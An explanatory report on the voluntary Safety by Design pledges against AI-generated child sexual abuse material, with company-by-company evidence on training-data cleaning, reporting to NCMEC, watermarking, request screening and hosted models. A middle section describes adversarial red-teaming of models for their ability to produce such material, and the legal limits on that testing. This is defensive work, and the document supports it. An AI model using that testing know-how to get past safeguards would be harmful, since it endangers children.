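# The Safety by Design commitments on generative AI and child sexual abuse: what was pledged, reported and checked

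## What the companies pledged and how they were to report on it

The Safety by Design commitments are voluntary promises that eleven companies made in 2024 to stop people from using generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to sexually exploit children. Two nonprofits organized the effort: Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which runs a network of people who work on the social effects of technology. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They accepted three principles, divided into nine commitments, and agreed to publish what they had done to meet them. Thorn has since issued four progress reports, the most recent in October 2025.

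### The problem in 2023 and early 2024

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Investigators prefer this term to "child pornography", which implies consent, according to Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026). AIG-CSAM is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI, including both fully synthetic pictures and altered photographs of real children. Thorn's wider term, child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), includes audio and images that sexualize children, text that offenders write to groom or extort them, text that promotes sexual interest in children, and advertisements and requests for CSAM. The distinction matters for reading the pledge because a model that only writes text cannot produce CSAM by Thorn's definition, but it can produce CSEM.

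In the United States, companies report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Those reports contained more than 88 million files of CSAM and related material in 2022 and more than 100 million in 2023, according to *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the paper by Thorn and All Tech Is Human that accompanies the pledge. AI-made images were a small part of the total. Thorn wrote in November 2026 that they still were, but that their numbers kept rising. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds and removes abuse images, found more AI-made ones in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

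Even if synthetic images are a small share of the files, they can do a lot of damage, partly because investigators search huge numbers of files for children who are in danger now and must rule out every photorealistic synthetic picture. Thorn and All Tech Is Human say AI has also been used to harm children directly. Offenders have used it to make new images of children whose abuse was already on record, sexualize ordinary photographs of other children, and scale up grooming and extortion, and some children have used it to bully others, according to the two nonprofits. They also worry about pictures of wholly fictional children, and cite research that links engagement with such material to hands-on abuse. This link does not prove causation, but it helps explain why the pledge makes no exception for fictional children.

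In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff writes in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024) that the training data of one image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, included CSAM and that the model can generate AIG-CSAM. Cleaning the data is only a partial remedy, because some models can combine things they learned separately, such as adult sexual content and innocent pictures of children. The pledge has a clause about this ability, which researchers call compositional generalization.

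### Who wrote the pledge and who signed it

Thorn and All Tech Is Human began organizing a working group of AI companies in July 2023, according to their comment to the US standards agency NIST, *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. Portnoff, then Thorn's vice president of data science, led the group. "Safety by Design" means building protections into a product from the start instead of adding them after harm has occurred. Portnoff told Marketplace that the online-safety team at Australia's eSafety Commissioner had established the framework. The working group then added detail specific to generative AI and child sexual abuse.

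The announcement came on 23 April 2024, but the lists of signatories from that day differ. Thorn's press release (2024) named nine companies: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. It did not name Amazon, which appears in same-day statements by OpenAI (2024), Civitai and All Tech Is Human's founder, David Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*. By 26 April, Thorn's own list included Amazon, in *A Safety by Design conversation* (2024). Amazon may have signed late, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess. Invoke, which makes an image-generation tool, joined on 16 July 2024, bringing the total to eleven. Thorn (2024) updated its announcement that day, and the updated version lists Amazon among the companies that had agreed in April.

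Some of the companies that helped to write the paper never signed the pledge. Its cover lists Amazon's AWS AI, Civitai, Hugging Face, Inflection, Metaphysic, Stability AI and Teleperformance beside the two nonprofits. Hugging Face and Inflection are not on Thorn's list of signatories. Teleperformance, an outsourcing company, promised only to support its clients in meeting the principles. Anthropic's part is less clear. Thorn counted it among the companies that had outlined the principles, but the paper only thanks it for review and insights. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed without being listed as authors. Hugging Face's absence is probably the most important, because it runs a platform on which outside developers share their models, and one of the nine commitments concerns that business. Civitai is the signatory whose main business is hosting such models.

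### The nine commitments

The principles follow the stages of a model's life. "Develop" covers training and testing, "Deploy" covers release, and "Maintain" covers everything after that. Each contains three commitments, which Thorn calls sub-principles. The table restates them in plain words and identifies the phrases that leave a company some discretion.

| Stage | Subject | What a signatory promises | Softer wording |
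|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | Training data | Find and remove CSAM and CSEM, and report confirmed CSAM to the authorities; keep away from risky sources; deal with the risk of mixing depictions of children with adult sexual content | "avoiding or mitigating" risky data; "addressing the risk" of mixing |
| Develop | Stress testing | Test models throughout development for their ability to produce AIG-CSAM and CSEM, and use the results in further training | "within the bounds of law" |
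| Develop | Provenance | Build ways to tell that an image or video came from AI, with people who try to defeat them in mind | "considering incorporating" watermarks; "as technically feasible" |
| Deploy | Products | Combat abusive content across AI products, work on prevention, let users report problems | None |
| Deploy | Hosting | Assess the company's own models and add safeguards before hosting them; set clear rules against models that produce abusive content | Only "minimizes" the hosting of outside models that generate AIG-CSAM |
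| Deploy | Developers | Publish what the company did to prevent misuse of a model, and support developers who build on it | "endeavor to provide" |
| Maintain | Harmful tools | Remove models built to make AIG-CSAM, and services that "nudify" pictures of children, from platforms and search results | None |
| Maintain | Research | Invest in protective technology, study how people abuse the company's products, keep safeguards up to date | None, but no amounts either |
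| Maintain | Platforms | Detect and remove CSAM, AIG-CSAM and CSEM, and ban them | None |

Some of the hedges have good reasons. A company that gets its own model to produce AIG-CSAM in a test may break the law, so a promise to test without limits would be reckless. The provenance wording is harder to defend. Signatories undertake to deploy solutions "such as considering incorporating" watermarks or similar signals, and a company could satisfy that by considering them without adopting any.

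None of the nine unhedged promises has a date, a number or a threshold, so each company decides what "combat" and "invest" mean. One of the firmest, the promise to report confirmed CSAM, partly repeats US federal law. As Thorn and All Tech Is Human note in a footnote, that law already requires electronic communication services and remote computing services to report and preserve such material. The promise therefore adds most for a developer that is neither. Nobody can enforce any of the promises as a contract with the public. In *An update on our child safety efforts and commitments*, Susan Jasper (2024), Google's head of trust and safety solutions, called the company's commitment voluntary.

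The companies also published different versions of the text. Microsoft (2024) reproduced all nine commitments in the first person. Meta did too, but made two additions. It promised that the principles would "be applied as appropriate", which qualifies all nine. It also added a bracketed note limiting the commitment on harmful tools to search engines and public-facing hosts of other developers' models. Thorn asked companies to remove the tools from their "platforms and search results", without that limit. With Meta's note, the commitment seems not to cover social networks like Facebook and Instagram.

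OpenAI published a shortened list of eight items, none of which covers hosting models. The provenance commitment appears as a promise to "deploy solutions to address adversarial misuse", with no mention of marking AI output, and the commitment on harmful tools appears as a promise to remove new AIG-CSAM from OpenAI's platform. OpenAI may only have been summarizing, since it also committed to the measures "as articulated in the Safety by Design principles" and pointed readers to Thorn's text. That full version is probably the better standard for judging whether OpenAI has kept its commitments.

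### Principles alone, or principles and mitigations

Companies could sign at two levels. All signatories accepted the principles, and some also accepted recommended mitigations, the more detailed measures that make up most of the paper. For example, under the principle on training data, a company is to detect and remove CSAM. The matching mitigation sets out specific steps, most of which an outsider with access could check: the company is to run detection tools on any new dataset unless it can establish that someone has audited it, tell the dataset's curators about anything it finds, write down the whole procedure, and train the staff who carry it out.

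Thorn and All Tech Is Human grade each mitigation by expected impact, either "incremental" or "significant", and by scope, from "narrow" (one company can do it alone) to "wide" (several may have to cooperate). They also note which kinds of company each mitigation suits, such as developers, model hosts, social platforms or search engines, and whether it applies to open models, closed models or both. They order the mitigations so that a company can start with the significant, narrow ones and work down.

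The mitigation on mixing depictions of children with adult sexual content is more detailed than the corresponding principle but less strict. The principle applies to all training data for image, video and audio generation, but the mitigation asks for "best efforts" and, apart from a rule for models that make people look younger, covers only open-source models.

Three signatories published lists of mitigations they accepted:

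- Anthropic listed seventeen and introduced them with the words "We are working towards the following". The list leaves out the marking of AI-made images, which fits a company whose models produced only text.
- Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* has twenty, under the plainer heading "We will". Among them is the separation of children from adult sexual content in its training data, with no restriction to open models.
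- Invoke (2024) also listed twenty, but sorted them into eleven that it still had to carry out and nine that it had already implemented. No other signatory's list gives a starting point like that.

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI published only principles in their announcements.

### How the reporting works

Thorn said in the press release that each participant had agreed to release progress updates, but did not specify how often. The companies' own statements range from Microsoft's "regularly" to Civitai's every three months. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report quarterly. Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed, while the other eight, including all the largest companies, chose to report once a year.

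Each quarter, Thorn sent each company a survey asking what it had done about each commitment and what figures it had on the results. Sometimes a follow-up interview filled in details. Thorn then compared the answers with the promises and listed what was missing under the label "Not Yet Implemented". This comparison, called the gap analysis, is the most useful part of the reports because it shows where a company's reported work falls short of its pledge. For instance, Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, said it had not yet built consistent stress testing into its development process, and Portnoff wrote that it would have to do so to meet the commitment.

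Each of the three quarterly reports also has a table that gives every company one of four grades per commitment: "not applicable", "not started", "some progress" or "no current gaps observed". The last grade means only that Thorn saw no gap in what the company chose to tell it. "Not applicable" also depends on the company's word. In its July 2024 pledge, Invoke described how it screens data "when we train models" and counted this among the measures already in place. A few months later it told Thorn that it developed no models of its own and had no training data to clean, so its grade for that commitment is "not applicable".

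The first report covers Civitai and Metaphysic, which submitted their answers in July 2024. Portnoff's second *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024) covers August to October 2024 and adds Invoke. Civitai and Metaphysic reported nothing new except updated figures. Metaphysic explained that it was raising funds, and Civitai said that other work had taken priority. Portnoff's third *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2025) covers November 2024 to January 2025. By then Civitai had moved up a grade on one commitment, and Metaphysic again reported no progress.

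The fourth report, which Thorn released on 21 October 2025, covers April 2024 to April 2025 and is the first to include the large companies. Companies could now answer the survey, link to a transparency report they had already published, or do both (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025, *Safety by Design*). Thorn offered this choice because of the companies' "differing levels of bandwidth, confidentiality constraints, and existing transparency efforts". The gap analysis also became optional, and a company could accept it for all nine commitments or only some.

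| Company | Agreed frequency | Contribution to the annual report | Gap analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Annual | Link only | No |
| Anthropic | Annual | Survey and link | No |
| Civitai | Quarterly | Survey | Yes |
| Google | Annual | Survey and link | No |
| Invoke | Quarterly | Survey | Yes |
| Meta | Annual | Survey | No |
| Metaphysic | Quarterly | Survey | Yes |
| Microsoft | Annual | Link only | No |
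| Mistral AI | Annual | Survey | Yes |
| OpenAI | Annual | Survey | No |
| Stability AI | Annual | Link only | No |

Eight companies answered the survey, and four of them let Thorn publish a gap analysis comparing their answers with their commitments. Three of those four had been reporting quarterly all along, and the fourth, Mistral AI, was the only newcomer to agree to one. Readers have to make the comparison themselves for the other four companies. Anthropic, for example, told Thorn that it was still setting up a way to keep known CSAM out of its training data. Its entry has no gap analysis, which would presumably have marked that work as unfinished.

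The links make comparison harder still, because each company decides what its own document contains. Google arranged its document by Develop, Deploy and Maintain, but it offers "some examples" of its work under those headings and does not promise to cover everything. The table of grades is also gone, and Portnoff and Simpson instead refer readers to a Thorn blog post, *Safety by Design* (2025). The post gives rough totals for the whole group, such as "hundreds of thousands" of blocked attempts to generate harmful content, but does not break them down by company.

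Thorn includes the same disclaimer in all four reports, saying that it has "not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" what the companies told it and does not warrant that the information is accurate or complete. A correction to the first report shows why this matters. The original version described how Civitai checked images that users submitted to the models it runs on its own servers. After publication, Civitai clarified that those models did not accept images, and Thorn moved the passage to the section on uploads to the site. The mistake could have happened without anyone lying, but it came to light because Civitai pointed it out, and the procedure has no step at which Thorn would have caught it.

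The working group considered outside checks, but the paper by Thorn and All Tech Is Human listed transparency reports and third-party audits under "further opportunities" instead of recommending them as mitigations. That category was for ideas that were still immature or out of reach for smaller organizations. The companies' promise to share their progress made up for the lack of transparency reports, but not for the lack of audits. Thorn (2025) describes a three-part strategy on its page of progress reports: publish reports so that the public can apply pressure, work with standards bodies in a way that could lead to third-party audits, and advise lawmakers. The standards work has moved forward. In September 2025 a working group at the engineering association IEEE voted to send a draft standard based on Safety by Design to ballot, and in December Thorn (2025) released a safety protocol for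 AI-generated child abuse that it had written with the UK AI Security Institute.

The future of the reports is less certain. On the same page, Thorn announced a move to annual reporting "for all companies who choose to participate", which reads more loosely than the original agreement that every signatory would report. On the timetable of the first annual report, a second would have appeared around October 2026, but none had turned up by early December. Individual companies may still publish on their own. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* still describes the company as a signatory and refers readers to its Transparency Hub for its progress.

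## Training data, testing and marking of AI output

The three Develop commitments cover cleaning the training data, testing models for abuse, and marking the images and videos they make. Most of the evidence comes from what companies told Thorn about the year to April 2025. Amazon's training data is the main exception, because the company gave details in 2026 after NCMEC and a US senator pressed for them.

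### Keeping abuse material out of training data

A developer has three main ways to clean a dataset. Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM, so it finds only files that someone has already identified. A classifier, a model that estimates whether a file belongs to a forbidden category, can detect material that nobody has identified yet, but it makes mistakes. The developer can also exclude websites with a record of illegal content.

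Google told Portnoff and Simpson that it uses hash matching and child safety classifiers at several stages of data preparation. It added that many of its datasets come from sources that already have protections, such as Google Search. In 2025 it still found "a number of instances" of CSAM in training datasets before it trained models on them, and it reported the material to NCMEC. Google gave no count and did not say where the files came from.

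Meta's policy is to filter all the data it uses in research, including the data for its Llama models, except datasets that people have fully reviewed and datasets from platforms that it judges to have standard protections. To judge a platform, Meta considers factors such as whether its terms forbid CSAM and whether it publicly says that it looks for and removes such material. A platform could meet both criteria and still miss some CSAM files, and Meta would not filter them out because the platform's data would be exempt.

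Anthropic was still setting up hash matching in spring 2025 but had begun running a general adult-content filter over images collected from the web. By January 2026 it had told Bloomberg that it searched its training data for CSAM and had not reported any from that data, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), The Star's reprint of Bloomberg's investigation. That could mean that the data was clean or that the search missed something.

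OpenAI answered Thorn in a single sentence, saying that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and that it reduces its processing of personal data. It gave Bloomberg slightly more detail, saying that its scans had found potential CSAM, which it reported to NCMEC. Thorn noted in an October 2025 blog post that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data. This may make such short answers harder to give in Europe.

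Metaphysic and Mistral AI both reported that they had checked 100% of their datasets, but the two figures mean different things. Metaphysic gets its data from film studios, which must guarantee by contract that it contains nothing illegal and that the people shown have consented. Its staff then look at every item and have found no CSAM. This is a strong check, but a company with billions of images from the web could hardly copy it.

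Mistral AI's figure refers to a filter for adult content. The company excludes some websites and then uses its own classifiers to remove all nudity, without examining what the images show, partly to spare its staff from seeing them. Portnoff and Simpson warn in a footnote that this kind of filter can miss CSAM. Abuse images often have low production value, and their makers may try to hide the location, so the images can look quite different from others with nudity. Some CSEM shows children in sexualized poses without nudity. Thorn therefore recommends tools built specifically for CSAM, together with expert review.

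### Models that combine what they have learned

Removing CSAM from a training dataset may not be enough, because a model can combine what it learns from innocent pictures of children with what it learns from adult sexual content. Thorn proposes keeping the two kinds of material apart in training, but nobody yet knows how well this works. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described an early result from her team to Mithani (2025) in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The researchers automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, but the model could still combine that concept with another to produce a harmless test picture of a child wearing glasses.

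The result is preliminary, and about 6% of the images remained, so it does not show that complete removal would fail. But real filters also leave some images behind. Metaphysic was the only company that told Thorn it separates depictions of children from sexual content. It said its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and its tools for estimating age generally performed worse. Mistral AI's removal of nudity should also reduce the risk, since it removes one of the two kinds of content, but the company had no image generator of its own. Google, Meta and OpenAI did not mention the problem in their answers on training data, although the pledge covers it explicitly. Thorn concluded in October 2025 that more companies need a plan for it, covering text as well as images, video and audio.

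### Amazon's million reports

Amazon answered Thorn only with a link to its transparency report for 2024. There, Amazon said that it scans the datasets for its own models for known CSAM, and that this scanning and its checks on hosted models led it to report 30,744 pieces of content. For 2025, it reported 1,098,047 pieces from training data alone.

The increase in reports was long misunderstood. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). When figures for the first half of the year came out, press coverage treated them as a surge in AI-made images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn partly blamed NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox that companies ticked for anything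 from a synthetic image to an old photograph in a training set. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had since found 99.60% of its detections to be false positives. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. Hash matching can produce this many false positives because some systems accept fingerprints that are similar but not identical, to catch copies with small differences. Amazon said that it had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold".

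This was sensible for cleaning data, since Amazon scanned billions of items and discarding a million harmless ones probably had little effect on its models. But it was bad for reporting, because NCMEC had to process everything Amazon sent. Companies pledged to report *confirmed* CSAM, and Amazon's reviewers confirmed the material only after the company had reported it.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC said that police could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user behind it. In a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in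 2024. In January 2026 it still maintained that it lacked the data for actionable reports because of how it had obtained the material. By April it had given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed files "where available", so it could evidently recover some of the information.

Amazon now has people review what it finds in scans of public web data before reporting it, and its reports now include source addresses and file names, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), which summarizes an August letter from NCMEC.

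On this evidence, Amazon did much better at removing CSAM in 2025 than at reporting it. It confirmed fewer than five CSAM files per million scanned, but the true rate could be higher because the scan looks only for known CSAM. Amazon is difficult to compare with the rest of the industry because NCMEC counted more than 12,000 other reports of CSAM in training data for 2025 but did not break them down by company. That count is also hard to reconcile with what Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, had told Bloomberg in January, which was that companies other than Amazon made only "a handful" of reports.

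### Testing models within the law

In red teaming, testers pose as malicious users and check how the model responds. Developers can then use the failures to retrain the model or improve the filters around it.

Google gave Thorn the most detail. It had developed over 19,000 adversarial prompts from intelligence reports, expert advice and synthetic prompt-writing, and in 2024 it used such tests to evaluate more than 700,000 model responses. The prompts cover several kinds of output, including sexualized images and grooming in text. These numbers show that Google tests on a large scale, but not how often its models failed or whether newer models failed less often than older ones.

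The same limitation applies to Anthropic's report that it tested 100% of its models for their ability to produce CSAM and CSEM. It said that its own child safety experts led the testing and outside specialists contributed. It also said that the results had sometimes led it to update its classifiers, usage policy and later tests, which suggests that the testing found real weaknesses. OpenAI said that it tests all of its image, video, audio and text models, but gave no figures. In its transparency reports, Amazon says little more than that it tests its models and applications.

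Metaphysic had done the least testing, with two trial exercises. It had chosen to work on its data first and planned to begin regular testing in early 2025. Mistral AI ran automated evaluations of its text and multimodal models and called further red teaming a priority for 2025. Thorn saw no gap in Mistral's testing.

The law limits how companies can test image and video models. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating CSAM, or attempting to, even to test a safety system, so it evaluates its models for child exploitation and "CSAM-adjacent" violations as far as the law allows. A company can also check separately whether a model depicts children and whether it produces adult nudity. If it does both, Thorn considers it capable of producing CSAM. But this only infers what the model can do, and does not show whether the company's safeguards would stop a determined user.

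Mithani found that US testers had no federal protection as of September 2025. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possessing CSAM, but a state exemption is no defense against a federal charge. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organization would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor, a law that shields responsible testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute them, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but it could withdraw that promise at any time. Because offenders might pose as testers, Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers without a contract. Newser reported that she was still calling for a safe harbor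 in early 2026, after a scandal over xAI's Grok. By then, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim had proposed legal protection for screening training data under new guidelines, rather than for testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*.

Britain has gone further with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets the Secretary of State create a defense for authorized testers. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that existing law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or exposed them to serious legal risk. The defense can cover making or possessing illegal images, and possessing AI models built to generate them, which the same Act makes a crime. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorization,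 charge fees for it and withdraw it.

This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it does not by itself make any test legal. Ministers must first write regulations, get Parliament's approval under the procedure set out in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, and then authorize each tester. The defense would apply only to offenses under UK law, so it would not protect an American company that tests its models in the United States.

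### Marking images and video as AI-made

Companies can help investigators rule out synthetic pictures by marking what their models produce. The two main methods are metadata and invisible watermarks. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as which tool made it and when. It can hold a lot of detail, and Civitai uses it to trace an image back to the account that requested it, but it is easy to remove. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, which a matching detector can find. It is harder to remove than metadata, though Meta concedes that its own watermarks may not withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

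The most common metadata standard among the signatories comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The table shows what companies told Thorn, except that Amazon's entry comes from its transparency reports. Anthropic is not in the table because its models produced no images, video or audio in the period.

| Company | Metadata | Watermark or other signal |
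|---|---|---|
| Amazon | C2PA, by default on its own image models | Invisible watermark on every image from those models, with a detector for the public |
| Google | Helps to develop the C2PA standard | Requires a robust method such as SynthID, its own watermark, in audiovisual applications |
| Meta | IPTC, a standard for photographs | Visible and invisible watermarks on its Imagine product |
| OpenAI | C2PA on all assets | Internal tools that help to recognize its own images |
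| Civitai | On all images and videos made on its site | None reported |
| Invoke | On all images | None reported |
| Metaphysic | C2PA on all models | None reported |
| Mistral AI | C2PA, through its supplier Black Forest Labs | None reported |

The last four companies, the ones that accepted Thorn's gap analysis, all had the same gap, as none had yet assessed whether its marks would withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The commitment calls for provenance "with adversarial misuse in mind". Invoke argued that its metadata is relatively difficult for an average user to remove because most photo viewers do not display it. That is probably true, but the commitment is about people who are trying to hide what they made. Civitai said it was looking for better methods and waiting for the industry to settle on standards.

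Models that anyone can download are a larger problem. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can mark every picture before the user receives it, but it loses that control once people run the model on their own computers. Thorn reported in October 2025 that adoption of provenance measures across open releases was "nearly zero". A mark can therefore help investigators set aside an image from a mainstream product, but they can infer almost nothing from a missing mark, because an unmarked picture could be a photograph of a real child or the output of an open model.

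## Detecting abuse in products and controlling hosted models

A company can run a model on its own servers, where it can check every request, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. The Deploy and Maintain commitments cover both, but most safeguards that companies described to Thorn work only for models they run on their own servers.

### Checking requests and results

A company that hosts a generative AI product can check the images users upload, the prompts they write and the output the model produces. If something looks abusive, the company can refuse the request or show a warning. Staff can then review the case, report it to NCMEC and ban the account.

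The table shows the automated checks that companies described to Portnoff and Simpson for the year to April 2025. "Gap" means Thorn listed the safeguard as missing, which it could do only for companies that accepted a gap analysis. The table omits Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI because they skipped the survey. It also omits Metaphysic because only its employees can use its models, and its moderators look at everything the models make.

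| Company | Uploaded images | Prompts | Output | Count given to Thorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hash matching | Classifiers | Classifiers | 859 uploads |
| Civitai | Its hosted models accept none | Keywords and classifiers | Classifiers | 338,292 prompts, 191 outputs |
| Google | Hash matching | Classifiers | Guardrails in the models | Over 600 uploads in 2024 |
| Invoke | Gap | Prompt monitoring | Gap | 3,302 prompts |
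| Meta | Hash matching, on its Llama API | Models trained to recognize abusive requests | Detection before the user sees the response | None |
| Mistral AI | Its own classifiers | Its own classifiers | Gap | 0 uploads, no figure for prompts |
| OpenAI | Hash matching and classifiers | Classifiers | Classifiers | None |

Anthropic reported to NCMEC all 859 uploads it detected, and Google reported all of the 600 or more that it detected. These figures do not show which company has the bigger problem, because they cover different periods and neither company said how many uploads it had scanned. Anthropic's figure also excludes uploads from customers who reach its Claude models through other companies, which do their own screening.

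Mistral AI's zero is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody uploaded CSAM or that the company's classifiers missed it. Mistral used to run Thorn's hash-matching service, Safer, but had stopped by the time of the survey and now relies on classifiers whose performance it does not disclose. Thorn saw no gap in this part of Mistral's work. OpenAI uses Safer, so Thorn is reporting on companies that use, or used, its own product.

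OpenAI gave the most detailed description of its layers. Besides the checks in the table, it looks for signs of grooming in text, estimates whether a picture shows a minor, and limits how users can edit pictures that do. Neither OpenAI nor Meta gave Thorn any counts, so the survey doesn't show how often these layers catch anything.

Invoke reported all 3,302 of its flagged prompts to NCMEC. Since it did not screen the images its models produced, those reports presumably concern what users asked for, whether or not an illegal image resulted. Civitai reports a generated image only after a human reviewer confirms that it is AIG-CSAM. It flagged about a hundred times as many prompts as Invoke but sent NCMEC only 191 reports of generated images. Invoke said it knew of no abusive prompt that its system had missed. This is weak evidence that there were none, because screening outputs is one of the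 main ways to find them.

Several companies try to discourage users as well as block them. Meta points users to hotlines, and Anthropic trains Claude to respond to apparent requests for CSAM with a prevention message. Civitai shows a warning and suspends users who keep trying. It said it had shown 1,691,460 warnings by April 2025, exactly five times its number of flagged prompts, and its January figures have the same ratio. Civitai explained that warnings appear earlier in its process than the final decision on a prompt. That could explain why there were more warnings than flagged prompts, but it is unlikely to explain an exact multiple. Civitai probably estimated the warnings instead of counting them.

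Human review protects users from false accusations and saves police time. OpenAI said that its staff review every flagged image and video, including hash matches, to reduce the burden on law enforcement. In 2025, by contrast, Amazon reported material flagged in its training data and reviewed it afterwards. Civitai said that it struggled to define consistent rules for reviewing images of drawn and anime-style children and passed borderline cases to its senior moderators.

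Anthropic and Meta said that they label AI-generated material in their reports when they can identify it, and Civitai includes the name of the model that made an image if it knows. Portnoff and Simpson want companies and hotlines to distinguish between AI-generated, AI-altered and unaltered files, so that police can prioritize finding children in danger.

### Models that anyone can upload or download

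When Civitai confirms that a model on its site was built to produce AIG-CSAM, it removes the model and adds its hash to a list. It then blocks new uploads of the same file and searches its existing collection for copies every day. Invoke does something similar with a list from Thorn.

This works only for models that someone has already identified. To assess a new model, Civitai would have to run it and look at the results. It has considered doing this on an isolated group of processors, with a fixed set of prompts and classifiers to check the output, but said it lacked the hardware to test the number of models users upload every day. Some models also produce abusive content only for certain prompts, so a model could pass the test and still be dangerous. Like red teaming, the test could also break the law if it produced AIG-CSAM.

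In July 2024 Civitai told Portnoff that it hoped to have a trial version of this system later that year. In the report to April 2025, it again expected one "later this year".

Portnoff suggested some signals that Civitai could check more easily in the meantime. It could use the tags on its models, since researchers had found that the tags for deepfakes and for adult content tended to occur together. The correlation was only 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match, so tags alone would make a poor filter. Civitai could also ask developers how they cleaned their training data and reject vague answers, though this would do little against developers who lie.

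Civitai has more control over models that run on its own servers. It adds small components called semi-permeable membranes to these models to suppress chosen concepts in their output. By April 2025 it had not extended the membranes to all downloadable models, including some from a family known to be able to produce AIG-CSAM. For this reason, it offers certain models only on its servers.

Developers that publish their own models face the same problem, because once someone downloads a model, the developer can no longer see the prompts, screen the output, ban the user or take the model back. Before release, the developer can clean the training data, train the model to refuse abusive requests, and forbid abuse in the license. Meta forbids such abuse. It also publishes Llama Guard 4, a model that can screen text and images for signs of child exploitation, but whoever builds on Meta's models decides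 whether to use Llama Guard.

Mistral AI relies on user reports to detect abuse of its open models. Thorn listed the lack of any prevention or deterrence as a gap and suggested training the models to answer abusive requests with a warning. Invoke receives no usage data from the open-source version of its software, so all its counts come from the hosted version. Portnoff and Simpson argue that open models should get the same data cleaning, misuse testing and reporting channels as closed ones. They also call for research into safeguards that would survive deliberate changes to a downloaded model.

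### Search results and nudifying services

The promise to remove abusive models and nudifying services also covers search results. Google told Portnoff and Simpson that in 2024 it removed over a million web addresses from its search results because of CSAM. That figure counts pages showing any CSAM, whether or not it was made with AI, rather than tools for making it. Google also described changes that help people remove explicit fakes of themselves from search results, but it did not mention removing nudifying services.

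OpenAI addressed these services more directly. It said it had investigated nudifying sites and used lists of allowed and blocked sites to keep them out of ChatGPT's search results. It also blocks pages where the IWF has confirmed abuse images. Mistral AI relies on the search company Brave, which scans for CSAM, but its answer does not cover nudifying tools. Thorn published no gap analysis of Mistral on this commitment.

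Meta's answer went further than its own version of the pledge, which seemed to leave out its social networks. Meta said it prohibits the promotion of nudifying apps, checks advertisements and the pages they link to, and had begun sharing information about such apps with other companies through Lantern, an industry program. It also said offenders set up new web domains after it blocks the old ones. Meta did not say how many advertisements or accounts it had removed, so its answer does not show how well these measures work.

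Civitai tightened its policy on nudifying tools after criticism from Thorn. In July 2024 it prohibited only tools advertised for nudifying real images of real people. Portnoff objected that people can use the same technology on children however its maker advertises it. By January 2025 Civitai had banned all nudifying tools, but moderators enforced the ban by periodically searching titles and descriptions. They had removed 4 tools by January and 19 by April. Thorn still listed the lack of consistent detection as a gap.

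Invoke said it could not reliably distinguish models built for nudifying from those that were only capable of it, because it did not see how their makers had advertised them. Thorn accepted this and recorded no gap. Portnoff and Simpson describe hosting and search as "untapped chokepoints", since neither model hosts nor search engines consistently keep abusive tools out.

### Documentation, agents and fine-tuning

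A model card describes what a model does, how its developer tested it and what its limits are. Signatories promised to try to include a section on child safety. Anthropic said it had added one during the year, and Metaphysic said all its models had one. Google and Meta described their general documentation without mentioning such a section. OpenAI said it encouraged responsibility among developers by working closely with its product team, but did not say what it publishes.

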